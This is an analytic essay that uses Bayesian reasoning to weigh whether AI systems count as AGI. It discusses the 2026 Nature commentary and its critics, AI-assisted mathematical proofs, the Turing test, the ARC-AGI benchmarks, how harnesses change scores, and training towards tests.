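Disagreement about whether a system is AGI can be evidence that it is. Hardly anyone argued about whether Deep Blue was generally intelligent. In the series of 1,001 systems, people would agree about both ends and argue about the middle. Suppose all somebody knows is that a system has a 10% chance of being AGI, and that people would argue about 60% of AGIs but only 20% of other systems. If they then learn that people are arguing about this one, they should raise the probability to 25%. The dispute makes the system less likely to be at the top of the series, but much less likely to be at the bottom.

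People may also keep disagreeing for reasons that have little to do with any particular system. Musser writes that after computers won at chess and Go, researchers redrew the boundary between humans and machines to keep them apart, and that AI companies now want to erase it. In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie described "essentially contested concepts", such as art and democracy. People argue endlessly about how to apply them, partly because calling something art or a democracy praises it. Aguilera Briones thinks "AGI" shares several, though perhaps not all, features of these concepts, and that more evidence about what systems can do will not by itself end the dispute.

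If that is correct, the arguments would continue whether or not AGI had arrived, so their continuing would be very weak evidence either way. But this prediction could turn out wrong. Suppose a future system clearly meets all the definitions in the table, and Hassabis's as well. If most of the sceptics then agreed that it was AGI, the dispute would have been largely about capabilities. Gallie's description would fit if they divided much as before.

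## Whether today's systems already count as AGI

The fullest case that AGI has already arrived predates GPT-6 Astra. In February 2026, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin, the linguist Leon Bergen, and David Danks, who works on data science and philosophy, published the commentary *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* in Nature (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026). They answered yes and said the evidence is clear. If they are wrong, they have collected a large body of evidence that certain systems are AGI when they are not.

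### How people judge each other

Chen and colleagues want people to judge machines' intelligence the way they judge one another's. In a passage quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they say of other people's understanding that "we infer it from behaviour, conversation and problem-solving". We do this without looking inside anyone's head, and the evidence accumulates without any single test deciding the matter.

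Philosophers call this kind of reasoning inference to the best explanation. Someone lists the possible explanations for the facts and accepts the best one, provided it is good enough. For example, a new neighbour might tell you how to fix your boiler, laugh at a joke about the council and spot a mistake in your sums. She could have memorised a line for each occasion, or a friend could be prompting her through an earpiece. But general intelligence explains all three without any coincidence, so you credit her with it, probably without noticing the inference.

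This is close to Bayesian reasoning. A good explanation makes the facts probable, and a far-fetched one starts with a low prior. But people can compare only the explanations they have thought of, and the best of those may still be false.

In an article for the University of California San Diego, Erika Johnson describes the three tiers of evidence that Chen and colleagues use. The first, the Turing-test level, requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second, the expert level, requires gold-medal results at olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The third, the superhuman level, requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. Chen and colleagues held that the leading language models had met the first two tiers. They did not require the third, because few humans would meet it.

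Much of Chen and colleagues' case is that a system can be generally intelligent without meeting several commonly proposed requirements. They argue that confidently stating falsehoods doesn't disqualify language models, since people have false memories and biases. Nor do they think a system needs a body, because Stephen Hawking dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. Models need far more examples than a child does, but the paper treats this as irrelevant to the ability they end up with, just as a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a year. It also doesn't require models to act unprompted, which the Oracle of Delphi seldom did either. In response to the objection that models lack any picture of the world, Chen and colleagues say that having one only means being able to predict what would happen if circumstances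 were different.

Several readers of Daily Nous thought these replies were too quick. Will Conner wrote that bodies may matter because an intelligent being must adapt to feedback from its surroundings, which Hawking did all his life. Elisa Freschi objected that the models' errors differ in kind from human ones, and another reader added that a human expert can usually say where their knowledge ends. Daniel Story pointed out that Chen and colleagues define AGI by the cognitive tasks humans can do, but call it bias to include tasks that involve movement.

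Most of the replies point to someone or something intelligent that lacks the same feature as the models, which shows that the feature is not strictly necessary. But lacking several such features at once can still count against a system. A restaurant can do without waiters, a menu, or tables, but a place with none of them is probably not a restaurant. Lacking even one feature can also be evidence against AGI when the feature isn't required. If learning quickly would make it more likely that a system is AGI, learning slowly must make it less likely, even if some slow learners are intelligent.

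### Why a person needs less evidence than a machine

Chen and colleagues also complain of a double standard, since people credit one another with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than already exists for language models. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, in a comment on Daily Nous, replied that this is ordinary good reasoning, not bias. He can usually tell at a glance whether an item in a grocery shop grew on a plant. If he knew that many people had spent a long time making imitation fruit that the shop might stock, a glance would no longer be enough.

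The invented test from earlier can illustrate this with numbers. Suppose you are 99% sure that an adult stranger has general intelligence, because nearly all adults do. If the test worked as well on people as on machines, a pass would raise your probability to 99.7%, and a fail would lower it only to 88%. For a machine that starts at 10%, a pass raises the probability to 26%. The person who fails is still far more likely to have general intelligence than the machine that passes, even though you applied the same standard to both.

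The test is probably better evidence of general intelligence in a person than in a machine. A person without general intelligence has few other ways of passing, whereas a machine may have been trained on millions of similar questions. Maudlin makes this point by noting that we learn more from a good answer if we know that the person had no phone to look it up on.

Maudlin gives a reason to require more evidence from machines, but not an unlimited amount. Four independent passes would raise the probability that a machine has general intelligence from 10% to 92%. Chen and colleagues can list successes in mathematics, language, science and practical reasoning, and if those successes are independent, they should soon outweigh a low starting probability. They are not independent if something other than general intelligence could produce all of them.

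### Whether success at many tasks is enough

Quattrociocchi and colleagues, who replied to Chen and colleagues in Nature, think there can be evidence that a system is AGI when it is not. A model that has learned the statistical patterns in an enormous amount of text, and then practised on material close to the tests, could do well at many tasks without the flexible competence that they say the term AGI originally stood for. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to recognise whether a photograph had people in it, even when they had never seen the photograph before. Quattrociocchi and colleagues note that this does not show that pigeons can reason flexibly about anything else.

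Quattrociocchi and colleagues also describe an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources under the same conditions. The models often reached the same verdicts as people but by different criteria. When the evidence was sparse or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models tended to answer confidently. The researchers conclude that similar behaviour alone provides no insight into whether the processes behind it support general intelligence.

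That conclusion is too strong, as their own experiment shows. They found the difference by looking more closely at behaviour, specifically the criteria and confidence behind each verdict. If overconfidence on unclear cases counts against the models, then well-judged caution would have had to count for them.

They also accept that a system with general intelligence would presumably do well on benchmarks. So they can agree that doing well raises the probability of AGI, while denying that it is *sufficient* evidence. Whether it is sufficient depends on how many systems that are not AGI would do equally well. If the probability of AGI starts at 10%, it reaches one half only if no more than about one in nine of those systems could match the record. Chen and colleagues appear to think the proportion is much lower, and Quattrociocchi and colleagues much higher.

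Their economic evidence is only loosely related to this figure. They cite an estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, and a study that found only a minority of firms report meaningful returns. Both date from 2025, so they concern much weaker models than today's. Firms can also be slow to make use of a capable system, as they can with a capable employee.

### A definition or a sign

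Chen and colleagues seem to make two different claims about behaviour. In a passage that the philosopher Edward Feser quotes in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* (2026), they write that general intelligence "is about having sufficient breadth and depth of cognitive abilities", where depth means strong performance. This suggests that doing enough things well *is* general intelligence. But they also say that we infer intelligence from behaviour, which treats behaviour as a sign of something else. Feser accuses them of confusing what would lead us to judge that a machine is intelligent with what would make it intelligent. He compares them to a miner who defines gold as a yellow metal and announces that the evidence for gold is clear.

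The choice between these claims largely decides whether evidence of AGI can mislead. If AGI is just doing enough things well, then any system that does them is AGI. On the invented test, the pass rate for systems that are not AGI would be zero, so a pass would be proof. People could be wrong about whether a system was AGI only if they were wrong about what it had done, for example because someone had leaked the questions or was secretly typing the answers.

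If behaviour is only a sign of AGI, a system could in principle produce any record of behaviour without being AGI. Maudlin's example is a gigantic look-up table that stores a good reply to every possible conversation and only looks up the right entry. It would pass any typed test, but he thinks nobody would call it intelligent. Its replies would then be highly misleading evidence of AGI, unless AGI consists in behaviour alone, in which case the table is AGI.

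Such a table would have to be larger than the visible universe. Maudlin rightly says that its size doesn't matter to his argument that intelligence cannot be a matter of behaviour by definition. But size matters a great deal to anyone who wants to know what a particular system is. Nobody has built the table, so its mere possibility hardly weakens the inference from good conversation to intelligence. The possibility of smaller systems that do something similar does weaken it, and Maudlin thinks language models are such systems.

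If Chen and colleagues are offering a definition of AGI, "the evidence is clear" means little more than that the models do well at many things. Most critics accept that, and anyone who prefers another definition can ignore the conclusion. If they are offering a sign of AGI, their conclusion is much more interesting, but they have to show that the rival explanations of the models' performance are worse.

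Their argument can also be read more charitably. *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (Salvaggio, 2026) traces it to functionalism, the theory that having a mind depends on what a system does and not on what it is made of. A functionalist can say that general intelligence is a set of abilities and that test results are evidence of those abilities. What a system has done is then different from what it can do, so its results would be misleading if it had merely seen the right questions before. But the look-up table would still count as intelligent if it could really answer everything.

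Feser goes further than Maudlin and denies that the best explanation is relevant. Nobody weighs evidence about whether the magicians Penn and Teller have supernatural powers, he says, because everyone knows their methods are tricks. He thinks the same is true of computers, because they handle symbols without grasping their meaning. In Bayesian terms, he gives machine intelligence a probability of zero, which no observation can change. One of his readers asked whether there is anything computers will never be able to do because they don't grasp meaning. If there isn't, Feser may be right about real intelligence, but his view doesn't conflict with using "AGI" for a system that can do what people can do.

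*Turing cycles (2026)*, another short reply, says that the commentary slips from "general intelligence" to "AGI", a term that makes readers think of C-3PO or Commander Data. It adds that human-level intelligence consists of many intertwined abilities, so the answer to the question in the commentary's title may be yes in one sense and no in another.

### The claims of September 2026

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Greg Brockman also described how people might later see it. If we look back in a couple of years and ask when AGI was created, he said, "I think it might be about this model". Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports that he particularly emphasized Astra's ability to operate a person's computer, filling in forms and working through spreadsheets, often at superhuman speed. Jensen Huang's announcement a few days later was also about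 Astra.

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, replied that he was very confident people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. His scepticism is useful because he specified in advance what would prove him wrong. But finding such things would show that Astra isn't AGI only if AGI means matching all human cognitive abilities, as Walsh takes it to. Chen and colleagues don't define it that way, and would point out that no individual person can do everything either.

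Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objected to inferring an "AGI era" from results on particular tests. She said that high scores show Astra is good at what those tests measure, and that no definition of AGI is stable enough for anyone to tell whether Astra has crossed into another category.

The AGI Society responded to Brockman and Huang by comparing Astra's results with the tests researchers have proposed for general intelligence. Astra scored 97.6% on a set of research-level mathematics problems, 72.6% on tasks that involve operating a computer, and 57.2% on a very hard exam covering many academic subjects. Astra has no results on some other proposed tests. The society could list only evidence from earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game and for a test of whether a machine can create something its designers cannot explain.

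In one proposal, Gary Marcus and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage listed ten very different tasks and said that completing at least eight would be strong evidence of generality. Fixing the tasks and the pass mark beforehand avoids the mistake of choosing a hypothesis to fit what systems have already done.

The society also warned against crediting one system with another's results. Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI disclosed a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion. According to OpenAI, an internal model more capable than Astra found the proof, and Astra then put it into a form that a computer could check. The proof is therefore evidence of what OpenAI can build, but it doesn't show that Astra could have found it.

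Talking about what "AI" can do makes it easy to confuse many specialized systems with one general system. If ten systems each excel at one thing, "AI" excels at ten things even though none of the ten is general. To avoid this, people can specify which model they are testing, which tools it has and who is helping it, and then count only what that combination achieves. Being able to specify this also weakens an objection from a reader of Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a post on a philosophy blog. The reader doubted that a language model is a single thing at all, since only human convention separates GPT-4 from GPT-5 or one conversation from another, but that goes too far.

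### What the mathematics of 2026 adds

In February, Chen and colleagues left open whether AI systems had reached the superhuman tier. Since then, AI systems have solved several problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, with widely varying amounts of human help.

In July, Anthropic's Fable 5, which had been on general release for a few weeks, produced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old claim in algebraic geometry. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter, says that the model worked alone, but Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* credits Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, with finding the counterexample using the model. The same month, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, another public model, proved a 50-year-old conjecture about networks. It returned the proof after one hour, although its user had told it to spend at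 least eight hours on the problem before considering giving up.

Work on the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, took more than a prompt. The hypothesis says that all of the infinitely many nontrivial zeros of a certain function lie on a particular line. An Anthropic staff member asked an unreleased research version of Claude to attempt a proof. It failed, but it showed that at least 67.2% of the zeros lie on the line. Mathematicians had previously shown this for 41.6%, and Claude drew heavily on their work.

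Alpöge announced a full proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November. The blogger Zvi quotes his account of the work in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge planned to combine two quite different ideas that had worked together in a simpler setting, and he guided Claude to a similar situation in the real problem. From there Claude supplied tens of steps that left him in awe and, in his words, "far outpaced me near the finish line". Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* quotes the mathematician Steven Strogatz, who described the pair as "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse".

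It is hard to say how much the human guidance mattered. Claude failed with little guidance and later succeeded with a great deal, but other things had changed in between. Alpöge's timeline begins with a related result that OpenAI announced on 6 October, and the model may also have improved. Success with guidance is still evidence, just as a doctoral student whose supervisor suggests the problem and the approach still shows great ability by carrying it through. Guidance also cannot explain the July results, which involved hardly any.

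Whether this meets the third tier depends on what makes a breakthrough revolutionary. The proof consists of 17 million lines of computer code, which several independent programs have checked. Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. The mathematician Maksym Radziwiłł complained that mathematics is about why something is true, which can't be learned from this proof. The mathematician James Maynard thought that once people understand it, it could rank among the "absolute pinnacles of mathematical results". Judged at least by the difficulty of the problem, the third tier has now been reached in mathematics, though Claude and Alpöge share the credit for the Riemann hypothesis.

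These results are strong evidence against the critics' explanation of the models' success, which was that language models are "stochastic parrots" that recombine patterns from their training data and must therefore fail on new problems. In February, a reader of Leiter Reports gave original proofs as an example of what such models cannot do, and saw no reason to expect any. No training data contained a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Anyone who thought that failure here would support the parrot theory has to accept that success counts against it.

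The models could still be specialists, however. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* suggests that the ability behind the Riemann proof may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding, so the same models might struggle to plan a wedding. The philosopher Susan Schneider uses the term "savant" AI for systems that are superhuman in some areas and far below human ability in others. According to *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, she uses the idea to challenge the common assumption that AI must progress from narrow to general to superhuman. If she is right, a system could be superhuman in one field without being fully general.

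In the earlier example, the system had a 10% chance of being AGI and a 22.5% chance of being a skilled test-taker before any test. Suppose the skilled test-takers are specialists that excel only at mathematics and code. Suppose also that an AGI and a specialist are equally likely to produce a great proof, and that no other system could. The proof then raises the probability of AGI from 10% to 31%, and the probability of a specialist from 22.5% to 69%. It is evidence of AGI, but it doesn't help distinguish an AGI from a specialist. If the system then also succeeded at a task outside mathematics and code, and an AGI were three times as likely as a specialist to do so, the probability of AGI would rise to 57%.

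After the Riemann proof, Elon Musk announced that superintelligence had arrived. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reports that Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, disagreed. He wrote that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours, but no car can yet drive itself everywhere, even though companies have billions of hours of training data. Other users answered that a 17-year-old has had 17 years of practice at seeing and moving, and that driverless cars already carry paying passengers.

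Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, drew the opposite conclusion from LeCun's. In Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals*, he says that the Riemann hypothesis is harder than the problems of nearly every other major human field, so a lack of raw intelligence can no longer be what holds AI back in those fields. This argument holds only if difficulty for humans is a good guide to difficulty for machines. The standard reason to doubt that is Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov at chess. A mathematician quoted in Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* compared the Navier–Stokes result to that victory, presumably to convey how historic it was. But today's language models are better candidates for AGI than Deep Blue less because of the difficulty of the problems they solve than because of the many other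 things they can do.

### Whether the failure of tests proves AGI

In *Quacks, Ergo Duck*, the technologist Mark Pesce (2026) argues, without relying on test results, that the failure of AI evaluations is itself the proof that AGI exists. Psychologists have struggled for 150 years to measure human general intelligence, because it is hard to divide into parts and keeps exceeding whatever they use to measure it. People who test AI now have the same trouble, and Pesce concludes that this is because they too are trying to measure general intelligence.

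If the failure of tests is evidence for AGI, then tests that work must, overall, be evidence against it. Passing good tests can still make a system a better candidate for AGI, because there are three possible results, as there were with Earl Warren and the saboteurs. The tests might work and the system do well, they might work and the system do badly, or they might break down. Pesce can consistently say that the first and third support AGI, provided he accepts that the second counts against it. In 2024, he would have had to treat the low scores on the ARC puzzles as evidence that AGI had not arrived.

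So the argument need not break the rule, but it is weak. Tests of AI fail for many reasons unrelated to general intelligence. Companies train their models on similar questions, and the test questions themselves leak. Some tests are also too easy for a narrow program, as a spelling test is for a spellchecker. And other things besides intelligence are hard to divide into measurable parts, as economists find with the welfare of a nation.

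Suppose that tests would break down 90% of the time if a system were AGI and 80% of the time if it were not. If they did break down, the probability of AGI would rise from 10% to 11%, and if they held up, it would fall to 5%. Pesce could offer stronger evidence by pointing out that models have reached the top of tests in many unrelated subjects at once, which a spellchecker could not do. But he would then be relying on how well the models did, which is the evidence Chen and colleagues started with.

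## How well tests tell AGI from its absence

The invented test's false-pass rate, the share of systems that are not AGI but would pass it, was set at 30%. For a real test, somebody has to find that rate. A pass raises the probability of AGI from 10% to 78% if the rate is 3%, to 26% if it is 30%, and to only 12% if it is 80%.

Doctors check a new blood test by trying it on patients whose diagnosis they have confirmed in some other way. AI researchers have no confirmed AGI to try a benchmark on, so they use human volunteers instead, which gives a rough idea of how often a general intelligence would pass. They also have plenty of systems that everybody agrees are not AGI. But these are usually older or simpler than the systems people argue about, so their failures may be weak evidence about the new ones.

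### Ways of passing that nobody has thought of

The false-pass rate is an average over every kind of system that is not AGI, weighted by how likely each kind is:

P(pass | not-H) = the sum, over all kinds, of P(kind | not-H) × P(pass | kind)

One term in this sum covers kinds of system that nobody has thought of yet. Suppose someone thinks a system that is not AGI has a 90% chance of being a familiar kind, which passes 2% of the time, and a 10% chance of being an unfamiliar kind, whose pass rate is unknown. If unfamiliar kinds never pass, the overall pass rate for non-AGI systems is 1.8%, and a pass raises the probability of AGI from 10% to 85%. If they always pass, the overall rate is 11.8%, and a pass raises the probability only to 47%. So even a 10% chance of an unfamiliar kind can determine whether a system that passes is probably AGI.

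Scientists often support a theory by eliminating its rivals, which works only if they have thought of the serious ones. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher of science P. Kyle Stanford argues that they have repeatedly failed to do so, and he calls this the problem of unconceived alternatives. Charles Darwin, for example, thought that children resemble their parents because particles from the parents' organs collect in the reproductive cells. According to Stanford, it did not occur to Darwin that parent and child might resemble each other because both grew from the same inherited material, though that idea fitted the evidence of the time about as well.

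If applied without limit, Stanford's argument would count against nearly every theory in science, including those that sceptics about AGI rely on. The weight we give the unknown kinds should depend on how hard people have looked for them.

### What a failed search is worth

One forum participant similarly argued that a machine's success is better evidence of general intelligence if people have already searched long and hard for a simple method and found none.

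A failed search for a narrow way of passing the invented test makes a pass much stronger evidence of AGI only if the search was likely to find one. Suppose there is a 50% chance that such a method exists, and that if it does, 60% of systems that are not AGI will learn it during training. That gives the usual false-pass rate of 30%. Now suppose people search for a method, with an 80% chance of finding it if it exists, but don't find one. The chance that it exists falls to 17% and the false-pass rate to 10%, so a pass now raises the probability of AGI from 10% to 51%, rather than to 26%. If the search had only a 20% chance of finding the method, a pass would raise the probability to just 28%.

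It is hard to tell which of these searches one is looking at. Searchers can try only the methods and computing power of their day, while a machine that finally passes usually uses new methods and far more computing power. Those advances might have produced AGI, but they might equally have produced a shortcut that no earlier searcher could have run. The search should therefore continue after a machine passes. If people still cannot get the same result with anything simpler, the pass becomes better evidence of AGI.

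### Chess, Go and poker

In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who were writing one of the first chess programs, thought that whoever devised a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". Two decades later, Douglas Hofstadter guessed in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* that a program that could beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, and might say it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry.

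Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second on chips built for chess, and scored them by rules that its engineers had tuned with the help of grandmasters. Its victory showed that enough search, with a decent way of scoring positions, could replace whatever Kasparov was doing. The earlier writers had never seen a good chess player that was not a person. No person can search that fast, so they were right that the false-pass rate is close to zero among people, but that estimate didn't apply to machines.

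Go has far too many possible positions for Deep Blue's method, and many people thought a program would need something more like human intuition to play it well. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one. Its neural networks had learned from human games and self-play which moves were worth considering. Poker adds hidden cards and bluffing, and in 2017 Libratus, a program that could play only two-player poker, beat four leading professionals.

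In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi with a single algorithm, given only the rules. ARC Prize therefore overstated the problem in 2024 when it complained that nobody could simply retrain a system built for one game to play another, and that researchers had to design a new one each time. But AlphaZero did need separate training for each game, and what it learned about one didn't help with the next.

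Even within one game, a system can score highly and still have a gap in its ability. In 2023 an amateur Go player, Kellin Pelrine, won 14 of 15 games against a program stronger than any human. He did it by slowly surrounding a group of its stones, a danger that a decent human player would have seen. Researchers had found this weakness by training another program to attack the first one.

This record of narrow systems passing tests is weaker evidence than it seems that one will also pass the next test. Until AGI exists, every pass on every test is a false pass, however good the test is, so we should expect an unbroken run of them until AGI arrives. The record is better evidence about the experts, who underestimated how often narrow systems would pass.

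### Five minutes of conversation

Conversation might seem a harder test to fake than a board game because it can turn to any subject. Alan Turing proposed it as a test in 1950 and predicted that in about fifty years a machine would fool an average questioner 30% of the time after five minutes.

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran the Turing test properly in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). Each judge, an undergraduate or a paid online volunteer, held two typed conversations at once for five minutes, one with a person and one with a machine, and then said which was the person. The judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time.

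GPT-4.5 got this result when instructed to play a rather shy young person familiar with internet slang. Without the character, judges picked it only 36% of the time. A paragraph of instructions therefore doubled its success rate, presumably without making it more intelligent. Judges also took ELIZA, a 1960s program in the same experiment that mostly turns a person's statements back into questions, for the human 23% of the time. A test on which ELIZA comes within a few points of Turing's 30% has a high false-pass rate.

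The five-minute limit and untrained judges were design choices, and an expert with a whole afternoon would be harder to fool. Even Chen and colleagues put the Turing test only in the lowest of their three tiers of evidence.

### The coloured grids

François Chollet gave each of his puzzles its own hidden rule so that programmers could not prepare for it as Deep Blue's engineers had prepared for chess. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that the puzzles, now known as ARC-AGI-1, could measure "a human-like form of general fluid intelligence". Fluid intelligence is the ability to reason about new problems without relying on what one already knows. Chollet also listed the test's weaknesses, including that nobody had yet established whether it measured what he intended.

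In December 2024 a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on the ARC-AGI puzzles within the public leaderboard's $10,000 computing limit, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. OpenAI had trained it on the public practice puzzles. Chollet called the result "a surprising and important step-function increase" (quoted in Willison 2024) and pointed out that earlier GPT models had taken four years to go from 0% to 5%. But he did not think o3 was AGI, because it still failed some very easy puzzles.

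Two weeks later, Chollet said that failing ARC-AGI-1 shows "a near-total inability to adapt", while passing shows only that a system has some fluid intelligence and "says rather little about how intelligent your system is" (quoted in Willison 2025). This is the coherent kind of scepticism described earlier, in which a fail is strong evidence against AGI and a pass is weak evidence for it.

Later work suggests that he was right to call it weak. ARC Prize (2025) describes CompressARC, a program that trains from scratch on each puzzle alone and solves 20% of them. It has 76,000 parameters, the numbers a neural network adjusts as it learns, while large language models have billions. Another network, with 7 million parameters, reached 45%. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model with 75 million parameters, trained only on ARC data in a little over four hours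 on a single chip. This model can only fill in coloured grids, yet its 76% is close to o3's 75.7%, though the comparison is loose because its puzzles were public and o3's were hidden.

One of the forum sceptics had predicted roughly this in 2024, suggesting that somebody could train a model on a huge number of similar puzzles. At the time, people had been searching for five years and had reached 34%. They took about two more years to find a shortcut, so their earlier failure was not proof that none existed. The small model shows that a score of about 76% does not require general intelligence, which nobody could have been sure of when o3 got its score. It does not show that o3 used the same shortcut.

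ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the grids but made the rules harder for machines. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the contest's technical report, each puzzle was solved by at least two of the two to ten members of the public who tried it. The average person scored 60%, while the released version of o3 scored about 3%, according to a forum post titled *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*.

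Narrow systems soon did better than o3 on ARC-AGI-2. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* presents a program with no neural network, which searches for short programs that reproduce a puzzle's examples. It solves 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for $0.000035 each. A ranking by these scores would put it well above o3, even though o3 could also write essays and code.

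By December 2026, teams had beaten this version too. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams scored above 85% on the hidden puzzles and that the best, Fields Model, reached 91.25%. All the winning entries are open source and can run without an internet connection.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the grids with small turn-based games that come with no instructions. The player has to explore, work out how the game behaves and what counts as winning, and then plan how to win. A narrow system might fail at any of these steps, so the false-pass rate ought to be lower than for the grids.

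At the launch, humans had solved all 135 games and no leading model scored even 1%. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview the best result, at 0.37%. But these percentages are not shares of games solved. For each level, the score is

(human actions / AI actions)²

where the human is the second best of ten first-time players, and the score cannot go above 1. A model that finishes a level in ten times as many moves as that person gets 1%, so the early models may have been less hopeless than they looked. Higher scores are also hard to read. A model that solved every level but always used 26% more moves than the human would score about 63%, and so might a model that played most levels perfectly and failed the rest.

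The scores then rose quickly. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* lists 0.43% for GPT-5.5, 1.5% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's Opus 5 jumped to 30.2%. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, ARC Prize attributed this to better reasoning, since the model translated the games into algebra and solved five that no model had solved before. GPT-6 Astra followed in September with two very different scores.

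### The harness gap

ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that feeds it a task, keeps its notes and carries out its actions. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% with the other, called a provider adapter, which preserves the model's reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long conversations. The run with the provider adapter also cost about $7,000 less.

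Other models show a similar gap:

| Model | Standard harness | Harness that keeps the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The 38.3% comes from OpenAI's own run, which The Decoder described in *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Faisal gives the figures for Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.2 Astra, and puts Claude Fable 5.2 first on the standard harness with 81.2%. Zvi had given 79% for Fable 5.2 in November.

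Many people compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which mixes the two columns. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) points this out and adds that, with the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to none. But the title overstates the harness's effect. Sol had similar help in OpenAI's run and still scored only 38.3%, so most of Astra's 99.9% must come from the model.

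The adapter's score is better evidence of AGI than it first appears, because the adapter contains no information about the games and lets the model remember its own thinking, as any human player can. The standard harness is more like asking someone to play chess when she loses her memory after every move and has only a notebook to go by. But a general intelligence might be expected to learn to keep a good notebook. A single harness also makes models easier to compare, which is why ARC Prize has one.

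How a harness affects the evidence depends on how it changes both pass rates. Suppose a harness that discards reasoning lowers the pass rate on the invented test from 95% to 50% for an AGI and from 30% to 10% for other systems. The likelihood ratio of a pass then rises from 3.17 to 5, so a pass becomes stronger evidence and raises the probability of AGI from 10% to 36%. A fail becomes much weaker evidence, lowering the probability to 5.8% instead of 0.8%. On these figures, if a sceptic counts Astra's 62.7% as a failure, it is only weak evidence that Astra is not AGI.

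A harness written for a particular task can make a pass weaker evidence of AGI. ARC Prize and researchers at Duke University gave Opus 4.6 hand-built software for one known game, and the model scored 97.1%. The Decoder reports that it scored 0% on an unfamiliar game. Much of the skill behind the 97.1% came from the people who wrote the software. If such help lets 80% of systems that are not AGI pass the invented test, along with 98% of AGIs, the likelihood ratio falls to 1.2, and a pass raises the probability that a system is AGI from 10% to 12%.

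The 0% is much more informative. Suppose that a general intelligence that had mastered one of these games would have a 90% chance of succeeding at the next, and that a system relying on somebody else's strategy would have a 5% chance. Failing the second game would then lower the probability of AGI from 10% to about 1%. So when somebody announces a high score, it is worth asking whether anyone changed the software after seeing the tasks. Nothing in ARC Prize's description suggests that anyone did this for Astra's adapter.

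Purpose-built systems have been catching up here too. Tufa Labs won the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, according to Faisal. That is higher than GPT-6.2 Astra's score on the standard harness, but contestants design their own software, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Small specialized systems took almost two years to match o3's first score on the grids, while contestants reached this score on the games in nine months.

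### Training towards a test

A company that wants a high score can train its model on tasks that resemble the test, even if the questions never leak. Suppose, as before, that skilled test-takers pass the invented test 90% of the time and other non-AGI systems pass 10% of the time. If a quarter of non-AGI systems are skilled test-takers, the false-pass rate is 30%. If companies train towards the test until half of non-AGI systems are skilled test-takers, the rate rises to 50%, and a pass raises the probability of AGI only from 10% to 17%.

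ARC Prize keeps its scoring puzzles private to prevent memorisation, but now thinks this is not enough. In its 2025 review, it says that a reasoning model can overfit, or become too closely adapted to a test, when the private puzzles are similar to public ones it has seen many times. ARC Prize noticed this with Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The testers had sent the model grids of plain numbers without mentioning ARC or colours, but its reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colour code the puzzles use. ARC Prize believes this familiarity helps, but cannot tell how much, or whether the companies intended it.

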